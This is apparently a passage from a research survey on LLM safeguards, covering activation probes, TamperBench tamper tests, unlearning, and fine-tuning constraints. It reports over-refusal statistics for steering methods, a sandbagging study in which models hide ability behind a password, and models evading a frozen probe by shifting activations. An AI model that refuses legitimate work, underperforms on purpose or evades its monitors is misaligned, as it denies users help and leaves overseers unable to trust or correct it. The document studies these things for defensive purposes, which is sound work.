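| Strength depends on a harmfulness signal (AdaSteer) | 85.3% | 16.9% | −6.0 |
| Learned to leave harmless prompts alone (AlphaSteer) | 79.8% | 10.4% | −7.0 |

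The selective methods are clearly better than steering everything, but all of them have drawbacks that can be missed by looking only at MMLU scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones from 2.9% to 29.2%. Most ordinary requests don't resemble harmful ones so closely, so over-refusal in normal use should be lower than in the table. It would mainly affect people such as chemistry teachers and security staff, whose legitimate questions sound dangerous.

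### Probes as monitors

A probe can also read the activations without changing them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score z = w · h + b from the activations h. In the two-dimensional example, w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4.5 give positive scores to both harmful prompts and negative scores to both harmless ones. The developer decides whether a positive score stops the answer, sends the case to a slower classifier or steers the model towards a refusal. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

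Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

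Long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 9,900 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the probe does not flag the prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. This helped with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data, and none of the improvements gave much protection against attackers who adapted to them.

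*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for a much larger model, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at each token, so its score reflects the whole conversation. A language model split the training conversations into more than a million pieces according to what happens in them, and labelled each piece separately. These labels teach the probe to tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

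With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces. Kimi K3, a language model that read only the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed earlier attacks on Beam, assuming that any attack the probe flagged would have been blocked, and the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The replay doesn't show how often attackers would succeed if they could adapt to the probe.

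Zou and colleagues had already compared probes with circuit breaking, using the same training data and setting the probes to raise about as many false alarms as circuit breaking did. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate over five settings was 32.6% with neither defence, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with circuit breaking. The probe achieved most of the reduction that circuit breaking did, without altering the model.

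### Training a model against a probe

If a probe can detect harmful activations, a developer could train the model to lower the probe's score. But the model might learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour, which would leave the developer with a model that is still harmful and a probe that no longer works. Mowshowitz calls training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is reasonable to research how developers could use a model's internals in training.

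*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from September, tests the worry directly. The researchers started from two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, and a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusals. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then had the model write its own answers and trained it to lower the probe's score z on each token. The loss per token was

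max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero once the score is −1 or less. A second term kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original. They compared three regimes:

- **Frozen:** the probe stays as it was at the start.
- **Updated:** after each step of training the model, they train the existing probe further on the model's new activations.
- **Retrained:** after each step, they discard the probe and fit a new one from scratch.

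In each regime they tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 probes applied to a non-linear transformation of the activations, where any one of the 16 could flag a token. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where lower is safer. The last column gives the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted after training, as a range over the four models in each row.

| Regime | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes | AUROC of a new probe |
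| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.84–0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models still complied with most harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts had shifted together until they were all on the safe side of the probe's fixed boundary. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting 4 from every position puts the harmful prompts at 3.2 and 2.8, below the threshold of 4.5. They are still as far from the harmless prompts as before, so a new probe with a threshold of 0.5 would separate them again.

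Refitting the probe prevents this evasion because the boundary moves with the activations. The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, and the models' behaviour changed a great deal. Whether the researchers updated the old probe or fitted a new one mattered much less.

After Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, was trained against updated probes for dishonesty, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The score comes from a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The model lost little or no general ability.

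Training against activations protected Llama better than training on outputs when the opening of a harmful answer was already in place. For the comparison, the Llama model without refusals was trained on 750 pairs of good and bad answers using direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no reward model. It scored 0.73 on this attack (lower is better), no better than before training. The models trained against updated probes scored 0.14 and 0.07, and even the original Llama 3 8B, with Meta's full safety training, scored 0.59. However, preference training did best on Llama against an attack that searches automatically for text to add to the prompt.

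A probe doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and after the harmlessness training the models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. A low StrongREJECT score therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned to handle harmful requests well. After the honesty training, by contrast, the model's answers stayed coherent.

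The last column of the table is the main evidence that training against a probe need not ruin monitoring. However, the researchers measured AUROC only on existing answers from a public data set. The trained models still represent harmful text written by others distinctively, but a new probe might not catch the harmful answers that the models still write themselves. The experiments were also short, at 50 steps or fewer, and used models of up to 14 billion parameters. Longer training of a more capable model would give it more opportunity to learn to evade a probe that keeps changing.

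This safety gain was also easy to lose. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the StrongREJECT score of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, but raised the original Llama 3 8B's score only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the small LoRA update that produced the new behaviour.

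## Which safeguards survive fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it as often as they like and keep the best result. A safeguard survives only if none of these attempts produces a model that is harmful and still useful. Most papers that introduce a safeguard don't test it this way. The papers on TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training each used different tests, so comparing their headline numbers doesn't show which method is best.

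Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on weight-based and activation-based safeguards. Every model they tested, with or without an extra safeguard, gave harmful answers after tampering and kept most of its general ability.

### The TamperBench protocol

The benchmark covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most are ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, before or after chat training. Five are versions of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an extra safeguard. For these five, Hossain and colleagues used the weights that each safeguard's inventors published.

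TAR is the only weight-based method among the five, since its training simulates an attacker who changes the weights. The other four work on activations: circuit breaking, latent adversarial training, contrastive representation learning (CRL, called Triplet in an earlier version of the benchmark) and ReFAT. CRL extends circuit breaking by pulling the activations for different harmful prompts together, so that the model can't distinguish them well enough to give a detailed answer. ReFAT simulates the loss of the refusal direction during training, so that the model learns to refuse without it.

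There are nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, three are openly harmful fine-tuning, and three are covert forms that attackers developed to get past the checks of companies that sell fine-tuning. The ninth leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal computation at run time. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the procedure is:

1. Fine-tune the model 40 times, with a search program choosing new settings in the light of earlier results.
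2. Measure each result's StrongREJECT score (higher is worse) and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.
3. Discard every result that has lost more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score.
4. Report the most harmful of those that remain.

Hossain and colleagues did 6,720 fine-tuning runs across 21 models and eight kinds of tampering. They ran a ninth kind at only one setting because searching over settings was too slow.

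Without the third step, searching for the highest StrongREJECT score reduced the ReFAT model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0%. The filter is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. If a model's true accuracy were 45%, its measured accuracy would vary by about 4 percentage points between samples of that size, almost as much as the loss the filter allows.

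### What was left of the five safeguards

The worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74 for every model. An answer scores 0.75 if the grader rates it 4 out of 5 for both detail and persuasiveness.

TAR did best. Compared with the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the worst case by 0.12 and the average over the malicious kinds of tampering from 0.76 to 0.41. After that tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. The extra refusals probably don't explain the whole improvement, because if the two models had differed only in how often they refused, TAR's average would have been roughly 0.76 × 0.62/0.90, or 0.52. The rest of the drop suggests that the TAR model's harmful answers were also less useful.

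TAR weakened the model even before any tampering. The model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model and 0.10 for guessing. Some of this loss was due to formatting, because the TAR model didn't name an option letter in 22% of its answers. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by content, the score rose to 0.24. The other four safeguards left the model's MMLU-Pro score at 0.40 or above.

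This low starting point makes TAR's worst case hard to compare with the others. The 10% limit applies to each model's own original score, so a tampered TAR model could pass with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.16, whereas the unprotected model had to stay above 0.40. Anyone who wanted competent technical help, whether an attacker or an honest user, would have little use for a TAR model that passed and could download a different model. The benchmark also measures compliance with harmful requests, whereas TAR's inventors designed the method mainly to keep hazardous knowledge from returning and found it much weaker at preserving refusals.

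After malicious tampering, the models with activation-based safeguards (circuit breaking, CRL, latent adversarial training and ReFAT) refused only about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, much the same as the unprotected model. CRL's average StrongREJECT score was 0.70, only slightly below the unprotected model's 0.76.

Circuit breaking and CRL were meant to stop hostile prompts. When Hossain and colleagues applied CRL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of an automated prompt attack fell from 15% to 5%. But fine-tuning changes the internal process that these safeguards disrupt, so a safeguard that withstands a wide range of prompts may not withstand even a little fine-tuning.

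A model can also look resistant because it isn't very capable. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.76 on average, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

### Stronger and weaker tampering

Hossain and colleagues strengthened several of the attacks between versions of the benchmark, which made the safeguards look worse. In the earlier version, CRL lowered the average harmfulness score by 0.25, and they called it the leading defence. In the current version it lowers the score by 0.06, although some of this change may come from a different grader. TAR's reduction of the worst case fell from 0.21 to 0.12. CRL lowered the worst case by only 0.01 even in the earlier version, and its harmfulness score rose by more than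 0.1 when the permitted loss of general ability went from 10% to 20%.

Weaker tampering gives the opposite impression. On Qwen3-8B, a weakened version of the attack produced a StrongREJECT score of 0.56 without a safeguard and 0.07 with one called Booster. Like TAR, Booster simulates an attack during training, but the attack lasts only one step. Its loss has the form

L_safety(θ) + λ · [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)],

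where θ′ stands for the weights after one step of harmful training, L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures what the attacker gains from that step. If it lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ, and training then looks for weights from which the gain would be smaller.

Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster to get this result, whereas in the full benchmark the attacker does the tuning. They tried 30 settings and judged each by how well it withstood the weakened attack that had worked best on the unprotected model. A developer who releases a model has to choose the settings before knowing the attack. Still, the fall from 0.56 to 0.07 is large, and it suggests that a well-tuned safeguard can frustrate someone who makes a limited attempt.

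Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences from their code or descriptions, with mixed results. A model they trained with TAR's original code averaged 0.717 against five attacks from the TAR paper, only slightly better than the unprotected model's 0.760. CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it more predictable to the model, cut the score after fine-tuning from 0.58 to 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to 8%, which is below chance. The model mostly repeated a worked example from the prompt instead of answering. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the fault may lie in the data or the training settings. T-Vaccine, which disturbs selected layers during safety training, also left accuracy at about 8%. Its developers had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so they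 might not have noticed.

### Fine-tuning with no harmful intent

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually made the models in TamperBench more harmful too, with only a slight loss of ability. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT after this kind of fine-tuning and 0.74 after malicious tampering. Versions of Llama 3 8B averaged between 0.41 and 0.62 after fine-tuning on harmless data.

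These figures probably overstate the effect for a typical user. The benchmark searches 40 settings for the most harmful result even when the data are harmless, while an ordinary user picks settings that make the model good at its new task and may never try the worst one. But the figures do show that a user can accidentally remove much of a model's safety training, and that checking the training data wouldn't have warned them because it contained nothing harmful.

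RSN-Tune is one of the few defences that deal with this case specifically. It finds the neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, leaves out any that matter for general tasks, and trains the rest on refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that it helped, using either their own version or the original code.

Chat-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after malicious tampering than the base models they came from, but chat-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful. The 8-billion-parameter Llama base and chat models both had a 10% refusal rate after tampering, but the chat model scored worse because its harmful answers were slightly more detailed and convincing. Tampering can thus remove the refusals a model learned in chat training but leave its ability to follow instructions, and that ability can make the tampered model more useful to an attacker.

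### How quickly hazardous knowledge returns

TamperBench covers refusals, so it doesn't show whether safeguards can stop a model from relearning hazardous knowledge it has lost. Rosati and colleagues tested this for ten earlier safeguards when they introduced SpecDef, which blocks training by increasing the curvature of the loss. They fine-tuned each model and counted the steps until its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%. If fine-tuning wrecked the model, they ended the run early and counted it as a success for the defender.

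The table gives averages over three runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. All rows except the one for *Deep Ignorance* use Llama-3.1-8B. ELM and gradient difference are both unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains a model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text.

| Safeguard | Accuracy at the start | Steps to 60% | Accuracy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2% | 20 | 62.9% |
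| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 62.1% |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 23 | 61.0% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 63.4% |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | 30 | 62.7% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 63.8% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 70 | 61.6% |
| Strong filter (*Deep Ignorance*) | 40.8% | not reached in 510 | 47.6% |
| ELM with SpecDef (α = 10,000) | 20.4% | never; wrecked after 10 | 19.1% |

The baseline model in the first row, which had no safeguard, took 20 steps to go from 48.2% to above 60%. Circuit breaking and ELM added about three steps to that, RMU ten and TAR 46. Models that had scored close to chance on release were nearly as quick to train as one that had never unlearned anything, which is strong evidence that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. Gradient difference has the highest step count among the trained safeguards, but its runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 26 steps)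 that it can't be ranked above TAR.

Some of the 20 steps may have taught the model the format of the test rather than any biology. O'Brien and colleagues measured 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on their corrected version of these questions, so the unprotected model here may have known more than its score of 48.2% suggests. Counting steps from the model's best score under careful prompting would better separate learning the format from learning biology.

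The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted far longer, at 510 steps, but this doesn't show that it was secure, because at three times the learning rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps. That was still roughly twice as many as TAR needed at that rate and more than five times as many as circuit breaking. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the filtered model had a different architecture and much less general training than Llama, and the table has no row for its unfiltered twin. In a later experiment by Rosati's group, the unfiltered twin needed nearly as many steps as the filtered model to reach 60% on its training questions, so part of the delay in the table could come from the base model rather than the filter.

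SpecDef has the lowest step count in the table but the best result for the defender, because its 10 steps are the time until the model broke down, which happened in every run. Rosati and colleagues also tried three curvature-aware optimisers, and the model broke down with each one once α was high enough. On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, α = 1,000 failed to stop harmful fine-tuning, but α = 10,000 stopped it every time. These tests don't cover an attacker who understands the method and can undo it by enlarging the model.

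The two evaluations differ on whether a wrecked model counts as a successful defence. Hossain and colleagues discard such models and look for another setting at which the attack works. Rosati and colleagues count the collapse as a success, which is reasonable in their case because the model collapsed at every learning rate they tried. If a safeguard makes the model collapse at some settings but fails at others, only the settings where it fails matter, because an attacker can always start again from the original download.

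### A locked capability that fine-tuning did not recover

A result from August 2026 seems to contradict both evaluations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then measured how much of the hidden ability someone without the password could get back:

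share recovered = (accuracy afterwards − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy).

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, getting it to 50% without the password recovers half of the gap.

Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on eleven models that had only the password lock. The figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 102%. When Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to the lock on that model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Accuracy with the password was still within 4 percentage points of the model's ceiling, so circuit breaking had blocked access to the knowledge without removing it. A fixed change to the model's activations had recovered 99% of the gap with the lock alone, but once circuit breaking was added, it did slightly worse than no change at all (−11%).

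Several things could explain why circuit breaking held here when it gave way so quickly in the other tests.

Circuit breaking had a narrower task in the study by Le and colleagues than in TamperBench. It had to block school science questions that came without a password, and it was tested on questions of the same kind. In TamperBench it had to block many kinds of harmful requests. The original work on circuit breaking found that it protects best against the category of harm it was trained on.

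The type of test can't be the whole explanation. Le and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers, whereas TamperBench grades written ones, but Rosati and colleagues also used multiple choice, and circuit breaking still failed in about 23 steps. Multiple choice can even make circuit breaking look weaker than it is. On a circuit-broken model published by another group, the fixed change to the activations seemed to recover 89% of the gap when only the answer letter counted. But the text the model went on to write was often incoherent, and when Le and colleagues required coherent text, the recovery was 35%.

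The effort put into fine-tuning may matter more. Le and colleagues don't report how long they fine-tuned the circuit-broken model or how many settings they tried. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking took an average of 300 steps to fail at the lowest learning rate and between 23 and 33 at the others, so the same safeguard could look strong or weak depending on the learning rate. Le and colleagues' fine-tuning was enough for the plain lock but may not have been enough for a harder one.

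The model was also much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in the other tests, and the result comes from three or four runs. A small model may have less spare capacity for learning a way round the block, but no experiment has separated the effect of size from that of the other differences. The most direct check would be a TamperBench-style search over many fine-tuning settings on the same locked model. Until then, the result is evidence that circuit breaking can make a narrow ability harder to recover, but only weak evidence that it prevents recovery.

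### Why thousands of steps became several hundred

Casper and colleagues found that safeguards withstand much less fine-tuning in outside tests than their developers report. Developers' papers often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by other groups, the best safeguards added after pretraining have lasted several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning have lasted dozens. Tamirisa and colleagues cut their own claim for TAR by a similar amount.

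The simplest reason is that a developer adjusts the safeguard until it withstands a chosen set of attacks, while an outsider keeps the safeguard fixed and adjusts the attack. Suppose a safeguard holds at 95% of the settings an attacker might try. A developer who tests five independent settings will probably see no failure (the chance is 77%), while someone who tries 40 has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Their results can differ even if both report them honestly. Casper and colleagues also point out that each method of simulating attacks during training covers only a narrow class of them, so an outsider is likely to try something the safeguard wasn't trained to withstand.

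The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands depends on the learning rate and the amount of data in each step. At the lowest learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a model protected with TAR was still at 30.7% accuracy after 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% after about 126. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate could have claimed resistance to more than 500 steps. A step in *Deep Ignorance* covered about 30,000 tokens, while a step in another study may cover a small fraction of that. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as measures in use, and a safeguard can look good on one of them and poor on another.

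Mistakes in the tests, such as the contaminated data and the software fault in the first TAR tests, accounted for some of the gap. Developers tend to miss errors that favour the result they hope for, and outsiders have more reason to look for them.

Casper and colleagues note that safeguards which withstand many rounds of fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A claim about how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is incomplete if it leaves out this damage.

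*TamperTest* proposes a measure that accounts for both problems. It tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning, whereas most evaluations test a model only before and after an attack. It multiplies the two scores at each point and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, but one goes from completely safe to completely unsafe at step 20 and the other at step 400. A test after 500 steps would rate them the same, but their areas are 12 and 240. A model that collapses adds nothing more to its area, even if it produces no harmful output, because its capability is zero. When the researchers applied the measure to open-weight models, several had defences that failed in ways a single before-and-after comparison could miss.

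Developers of leading open-weight models have published very few results from harmful fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running these tests before release. Fine-tuning tests also don't cover everything that an open-weight safeguard has to withstand. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that two methods designed to resist tampering also failed, to differing degrees, without fine-tuning.

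Even an accurate count of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be in practice. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. For anyone who already has the data and knows how to use it, needing 66 steps instead of 23, or several thousand instead of several hundred, would then mostly mean a longer wait. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, and whether the difficulty of getting suitable data would be one.

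## Fine-tuning run by the developer: protecting refusals and keeping monitors accurate

A company that fine-tunes its own model, or sells fine-tuning as a service, has an advantage over the developer of an open-weight model because it runs the training. It can restrict which weights change, penalise unwanted changes in the activations and test the result before anyone uses it. Fine-tuning can still weaken the model's refusals, even when the data are harmless. It can also shift the activations that the company's monitoring probes rely on, making probes that worked before training unreliable.

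### Restricting the weight update

Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, restricts the fine-tuning update to directions the developer associates with safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that defences of this kind usually find those directions by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe LoRA as a correction made after fine-tuning that uses a cosine-similarity threshold to select which LoRA updates to project onto these directions. Projecting an update keeps the part that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. If (1, 0) were the only permitted direction, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0).

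Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from harmful prompts instead. Let W be a weight matrix and let the columns of X be the inputs that reach it when the original model correctly refuses such prompts. Fine-tuning adds ΔW, and the layer's output on those inputs stays the same if

(W + ΔW)·X = W·X, which means ΔW·X = 0.

Suppose harmful prompts send the input (3, 4) to a layer with two weights, and fine-tuning would add (1, 2) to those weights. The output on that input would change by 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Removing the part of the update that points along (3, 4) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which does not change the output on that input. On an input at right angles to the harmful one, such as (4, −3), the output still changes by −2. On an input in between, such as (5, 0), the output changes by −1.6 instead of 5, so this constraint can interfere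 with learning on prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Inputs from real harmful prompts have at least a small component in almost every direction. Peng and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of these inputs, and permit updates only along eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues, because the inputs have almost no component in those directions. The calculation took 18 minutes for Llama-2-7B, and a developer needs to do it only once per model.

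### Penalising drift in the activations

The limit on ΔW·X assumes that the layer's inputs X stay the same for harmful prompts. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers, X changes too. Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on activations and call the combination Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC).

The penalty uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues trained one on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses, and selected the 100 features most closely tied to safety. Before fine-tuning, they record the values z₀ of these features on a set of harmful prompts. At each training step they run some harmful prompts through the current model, measure the new values z, and minimise

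L_task + λ · (average of ‖z − z₀‖²),

with λ = 0.5. The other features can change freely, which leaves the model room to learn its new task.

### Does either limit suffice on its own?

Peng and colleagues argue that limiting only weights or only activations can't preserve safety. They consider one layer, y = f(W·h), where h is its input and f is applied to each number separately. If fine-tuning moves the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW and the input from h₀ to h₀ + Δh, the output moves by about

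Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀),

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The approximation drops the product ΔW·Δh. A limit on the weights makes ΔW small but leaves the term W₀Δh. A limit on the activations makes Δh small but leaves ΔW h₀, and on harmful prompts unlike the ones the developer checked, that term could be anything.

The scalar network h = a·x, y = b·h shows how far this argument holds. If a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, and the second layer is the one in the formula, then W₀ is 3 and h₀ is 2.

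| What fine-tuning changes | h | y | Actual change in y | Change by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a rises to 2.5, b stays at 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| b rises to 3.5, h stays at 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| a rises to 2.5, b rises to 3.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, protecting b doesn't protect the output, because the change in a changes h. For a fixed input, activations change only if an earlier weight changes, so a developer who froze every weight wouldn't need to limit activations. The argument therefore applies to partial limits, which protect only some layers or directions.

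Any limit on weight changes has to be partial, because a model with all its weights frozen can't learn. CWAC projects only the updates to the feed-forward output matrix in each of the middle layers. All other weights train without a projection. Even a small permitted change can matter, since later layers may amplify it. For example, with a = 0.01 and b = 600, which also give y = 6x, raising a by 0.01 doubles the output.

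### How CWAC performed

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 harmless examples each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories and solving school maths problems. They then measured the share of answers to new harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Averaged over the tasks, this share was lower with CWAC than with any of the five published defences in the comparison. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.6% with the best of the five defences and 9.8% with CWAC.

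A separate set of runs compared CWAC with each of its halves alone. The table shows the harmful scores averaged over the three tasks. Two of the averages printed in the paper don't match its task scores, so these are recalculated.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight limit only | Activation limit only | Both (CWAC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
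| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Either limit alone removed most of the harm, and the weight limit did better than the activation limit on every model. Combining them, as CWAC does, helped on three models, but on Mistral-7B the weight limit alone did better. This contradicts the paper's claim that the combination always gives the lowest harmful scores. The table gives single figures without error bars, and results seem to vary a good deal between runs, since ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma reached 87.6% on the maths task in the main comparison but 75.1% in this one. A gap of 2 points, as on Llama-2-7B, may therefore be due to chance.

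CWAC also helped when customers' data included harmful examples. When these made up 5% of the film-review data, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 72.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.5% with CWAC. When they made up half the data, CWAC's score was 30.8%. A high learning rate was a bigger problem, with CWAC's score reaching 68% at 10⁻⁴, five times the default. A developer who controls the training can avoid such rates, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use any rate and leave out both limits.

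### Is there a separate safety part of the weights?

Safe LoRA and similar methods assume that safety occupies its own directions in weight space. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the main directions of the update that had turned the base model into a chat model with the updates from fine-tuning on maths problems and from fine-tuning on harmful conversations.

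The harmful update was no more concentrated in the alignment directions than the maths update was. For both updates, keeping only the part along those directions preserved more of the increase in harmfulness or maths ability than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which changing the weights has a large effect on behaviour.

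They then trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. For Qwen-2.5 7B, this raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. If harm had its own directions, removing them should have reversed the rise in harmfulness and kept the gain in maths accuracy. Removing the alignment directions reduced both. It lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, and lowered harmfulness by about the same amount.

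If a safety subspace exists elsewhere in the weights, the updates from safety training and harmful training, which push refusals in opposite directions, should overlap strongly. But the greatest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates in the chat models, and between the maths and safety updates in models trained only for safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in activations. The main directions used by two sets of harmful prompts weren't consistently closer to each other than to those used by maths prompts. This is evidence against the idea that a developer can isolate a set of directions that only harmful prompts use. A linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, because two groups of points can share a main direction yet be perfectly separated by a small offset at right angles to it.

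These findings are a serious problem for limits based on the difference between chat and base weights. They apply less directly to CWAC's projection, which is computed from the inputs that harmful prompts produce. If harmless prompts use the same directions, the projection should make new tasks harder to learn. In the ablation, the weight limit alone did lower average accuracy on all four models, by 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Adding the activation penalty raised accuracy above that of ordinary fine-tuning, which is surprising because the penalty is an extra restriction.

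### Changing the coordinates

Kim and colleagues offer a partial reply to Ponkshe and colleagues. They accept that safety is spread across many individual weights but suggest that it may be more concentrated in certain combinations of weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, works in four steps:

1. Run harmful prompts with refusals through the model, collect the inputs to each weight matrix W, and compute their main directions, which form a rotation matrix U.
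2. Rewrite the weights as W·U, so that each new number is a combination of old ones.
3. Find the 10% of these numbers to which the loss on refusals is most sensitive, and freeze them.
4. Fine-tune the rest on the new task.

For two weights w₁ and w₂, the method might freeze the combination 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Fine-tuning could still raise w₁ by 4 and lower w₂ by 3, because the combination would stay the same.

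Kim and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a successful attack. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on maths, the average attack success rate was 20.8% with ordinary training and 6.9% with WSR-Tune, and maths accuracy was 41.2% and 39.0% respectively. WSR-Tune made less difference on newer models, lowering the success rate from 9.3% to 5.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.4% to 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B.

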